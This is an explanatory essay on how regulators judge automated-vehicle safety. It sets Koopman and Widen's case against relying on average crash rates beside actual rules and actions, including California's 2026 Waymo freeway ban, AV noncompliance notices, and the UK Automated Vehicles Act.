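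The law does not excuse a person's offense because of their good record. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024), an engineer and a law professor, write that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide. A driver with a perfect 40-year record who runs a red light while drunk is still guilty, although the record may reduce the penalty. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computer drivers, with the manufacturer held responsible. They describe US law on this as unsettled.

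Suppose human drivers run 1 red light in 1,000 and an automated fleet runs 1 in 100,000. The fleet runs red lights a hundredth as often. But if one of its cars runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist still had the right of way, and the fleet's better average does not excuse the failure.

Penalties are harder to transfer from people to fleets. The same software drives every car, so a rule that takes away a driver's licence for one reckless act would ground the whole fleet. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars drive about 190 human lifetimes' worth of miles in a year, using Tesla's figure of 1.1 million miles per lifetime. Even very good human drivers would do some reckless things over that many miles. Koopman acknowledges that counting licence points for a fleet is complicated, but thinks it can't be right to ignore reckless driving until it kills someone.

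### Koopman's further conditions

Koopman accepts that a fleet should do no more harm on average than comparable human drivers, and adds seven conditions. For each one, the second column of the table gives an invented fleet that looks better than average by some measure but fails the condition.

| Koopman's condition | A fleet that fails it |
|---|---|
| No more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles | 10% fewer crashes than the average car, when new cars with human drivers have 15% fewer |
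| Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver | Causes 5 crashes instead of 40, but other drivers hit it 20 times instead of 10 |
| No substantial increase in risk for an identifiable group | 180 injuries instead of 1,000, but 30 children near school buses instead of 10 |
| No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | Half as many injuries, but 12 of them from driving into floodwater |
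| Obeys road rules unless there is a good reason not to | Half as many crashes, but runs a red light 800 times in 8 million crossings |
| No behaviour that could cost a person their licence | Half as many deaths, but one from speeding through a school zone |
| Follows the industry's safety standards | 10 million miles without a serious injury, but no analysis of what happens if a sensor fails |
| No increase in harm per person across the transport system | 20% fewer crashes per mile, but 30% more miles, so 4% more crashes |

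Koopman treats these conditions as thresholds, an approach he borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. A design must be good enough on every condition, though it doesn't have to be perfect on any, and a large margin on one can't make up for failing another.

Several of the conditions are rates, such as the rate for one group of victims or for the whole population. Koopman mainly objects to relying on a single rate.

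The drawback of this approach is that a fleet could fail one condition while preventing many injuries. Koopman accepts that the cars might save somewhat fewer lives at first. This tradeoff is easier to defend if the regulator restricts the fleet only where it fails. Keeping cars away from school buses until the software works would sacrifice very little of the safety benefit, while grounding a fleet like Waymo's would lead to several more injury crashes a week.

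### What regulators act on

Under US defect law, a car must not pose an "unreasonable risk". In practice, NHTSA mostly applies this standard to patterns of failure in particular features and behaviours rather than to a car's overall crash rate. Its Tesla red-light investigation began with 58 reports and no count of miles driven, and Waymo's school-bus recall followed incidents in which nobody was hurt.

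Looking only for defects can miss cars that are unsafe on average. Koopman imagines a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old, with poor judgment but no particular fault that engineers could identify and fix. If such cars replaced most drivers, the roads could become more dangerous, yet NHTSA would have no defect on which to base a recall. Regulators therefore need to consider crash rates as well as defects.

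California's freeway ban shows a regulator acting on a pattern of failures despite a good average. In June 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo filed a recall report saying its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. On 5 November, after the company had resumed freeway service, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

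Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that nobody was hurt in the Route 101 closure and there was no collision. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but three cars making the same mistake at the same closure suggests a shared weakness. Its 82% and 95% reductions in crashes don't address this concern, because they cover only surface streets. The ban still allows surface-street rides and freeway testing with a specialist at the wheel. To get it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

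Cruise lost its California permits for both deployment and driverless testing after its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The company had claimed a far better average than human drivers, as Koopman noted in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International. But Cruise had also failed to report the crash fully, so the case doesn't clearly show one crash outweighing a good rate.

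Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes penalties that affect the company's permit, though news reports call the notices traffic tickets. The company must send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car endangered someone. Missing the deadline can lead to restriction, suspension or loss of the permit.

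After receiving a notice, the department investigates and decides what the company must fix, according to The Washington Times (2026). Repeated or severe violations can bring increasingly tough penalties, up to loss of the permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. One notice is therefore enough to start an investigation, but the penalty depends partly on whether violations recur.

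The department can also limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in. Before deployment, a company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles. Human drivers would have about 0.2 police-reported crashes in that distance on surface streets, so the mileage alone provides almost no evidence about a crash rate. Most of the evidence has to come from the safety case the company must also submit, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

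The rules that protect emergency crews don't depend on how a fleet's crash rate compares with that of human drivers. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and companies have two minutes to tell their fleets to leave. California will also fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The federal Department of Transportation has told developers that a vehicle that can't safely interact with first responders "is a danger to the general public" (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

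### Britain and international rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes a standard for the driver and one for the roads as a whole. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be.

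The first standard is probably the stricter one, because a fleet slightly safer than the average driver could improve road safety and still be less safe than a careful driver. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, so a fleet that ran red lights without causing harm could still fail.

The UK government opened a consultation on the draft principles on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The principles will help it decide which vehicles to authorise. In its consultation document, the government suggests that the regulator might also use them when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction. The remaining regulations are due by the second half of 2027, according to the *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. The road safety group PACTS (2024) notes that the government has also planned a fairness principle, intended to keep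 driverless cars from making things worse for vulnerable road users.

Germany's ethics commission took a similar position in 2017. Koopman and Widen report that it considered licensing automated cars unjustifiable unless they promised less harm than human driving, but accepted the unavoidable remaining risks if they met that condition. A 2020 European Commission report added that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. These are recommendations, whereas UN Regulation 157 is a binding international rule. It sets tests for one feature, automated lane keeping in slow motorway traffic, so a car can pass without anybody knowing its crash rate.

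### What the rate can decide

A regulator deciding whether a fleet should expand needs its crash rate, because the expected number of injuries depends on it. A traveller comparing a robotaxi with a human driver needs the rate too. An insurer can set a price without knowing why any particular crash happened. If a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the insurer should expect about 67 in the next 100 million miles, and can allow for the chance of more.

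Fault depends on what the car did in the particular crash. If the car ran a red light and hit a cyclist who had a green one, the fleet's record at other crossings doesn't change who was at fault. That record may affect the penalty, as a clean record does for a person.

The duty to fix a defect depends partly on the rate of harm from that defect. According to Koopman and Widen, US regulators consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether a better design is feasible. Suppose a defect injures one person per 100 million miles in a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year. Fixing it would prevent two injuries a year, and whether the company must do so depends on the severity of the injuries, the cost of the fix and any new risk the fix creates. The human crash rate is irrelevant because the choice is between the same fleet with and without the defect.

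Compensation doesn't depend on the fleet's rate either. The injured cyclist has the same medical bills whether the fleet has had one such crash or a thousand. The company can use the rate to work out how much money to set aside for claims like this one.
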